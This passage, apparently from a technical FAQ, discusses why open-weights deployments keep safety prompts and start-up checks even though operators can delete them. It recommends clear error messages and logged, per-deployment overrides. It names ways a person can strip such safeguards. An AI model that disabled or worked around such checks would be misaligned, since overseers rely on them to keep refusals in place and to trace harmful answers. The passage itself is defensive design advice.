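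### Why bother, if users can remove the safeguards?

Anyone who runs an open-weights model can delete the safety prompt, edit the template or disable a start-up check. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the same person controls the software that checks it.

These measures are meant for a shop or hospital that wants the model's refusals and has lost them by accident, not to stop people who want a model without refusals. Such a deployer has no reason to bypass an error message that explains what is missing. curl's change to its certificate setting also dealt with accidents rather than deliberate choices.

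The realistic danger is that an honest developer disables a check because it is in the way. Someone who sees a confusing error an hour before a launch may copy the first workaround they find online. The error message should therefore give the correct fix, such as the name of the missing template file, and the fix should take less effort than the workaround. If the developer still chooses to run without the check, that choice should apply only to that deployment and appear in its logs, so that a colleague who later investigates a harmful answer can see that someone turned the check off.
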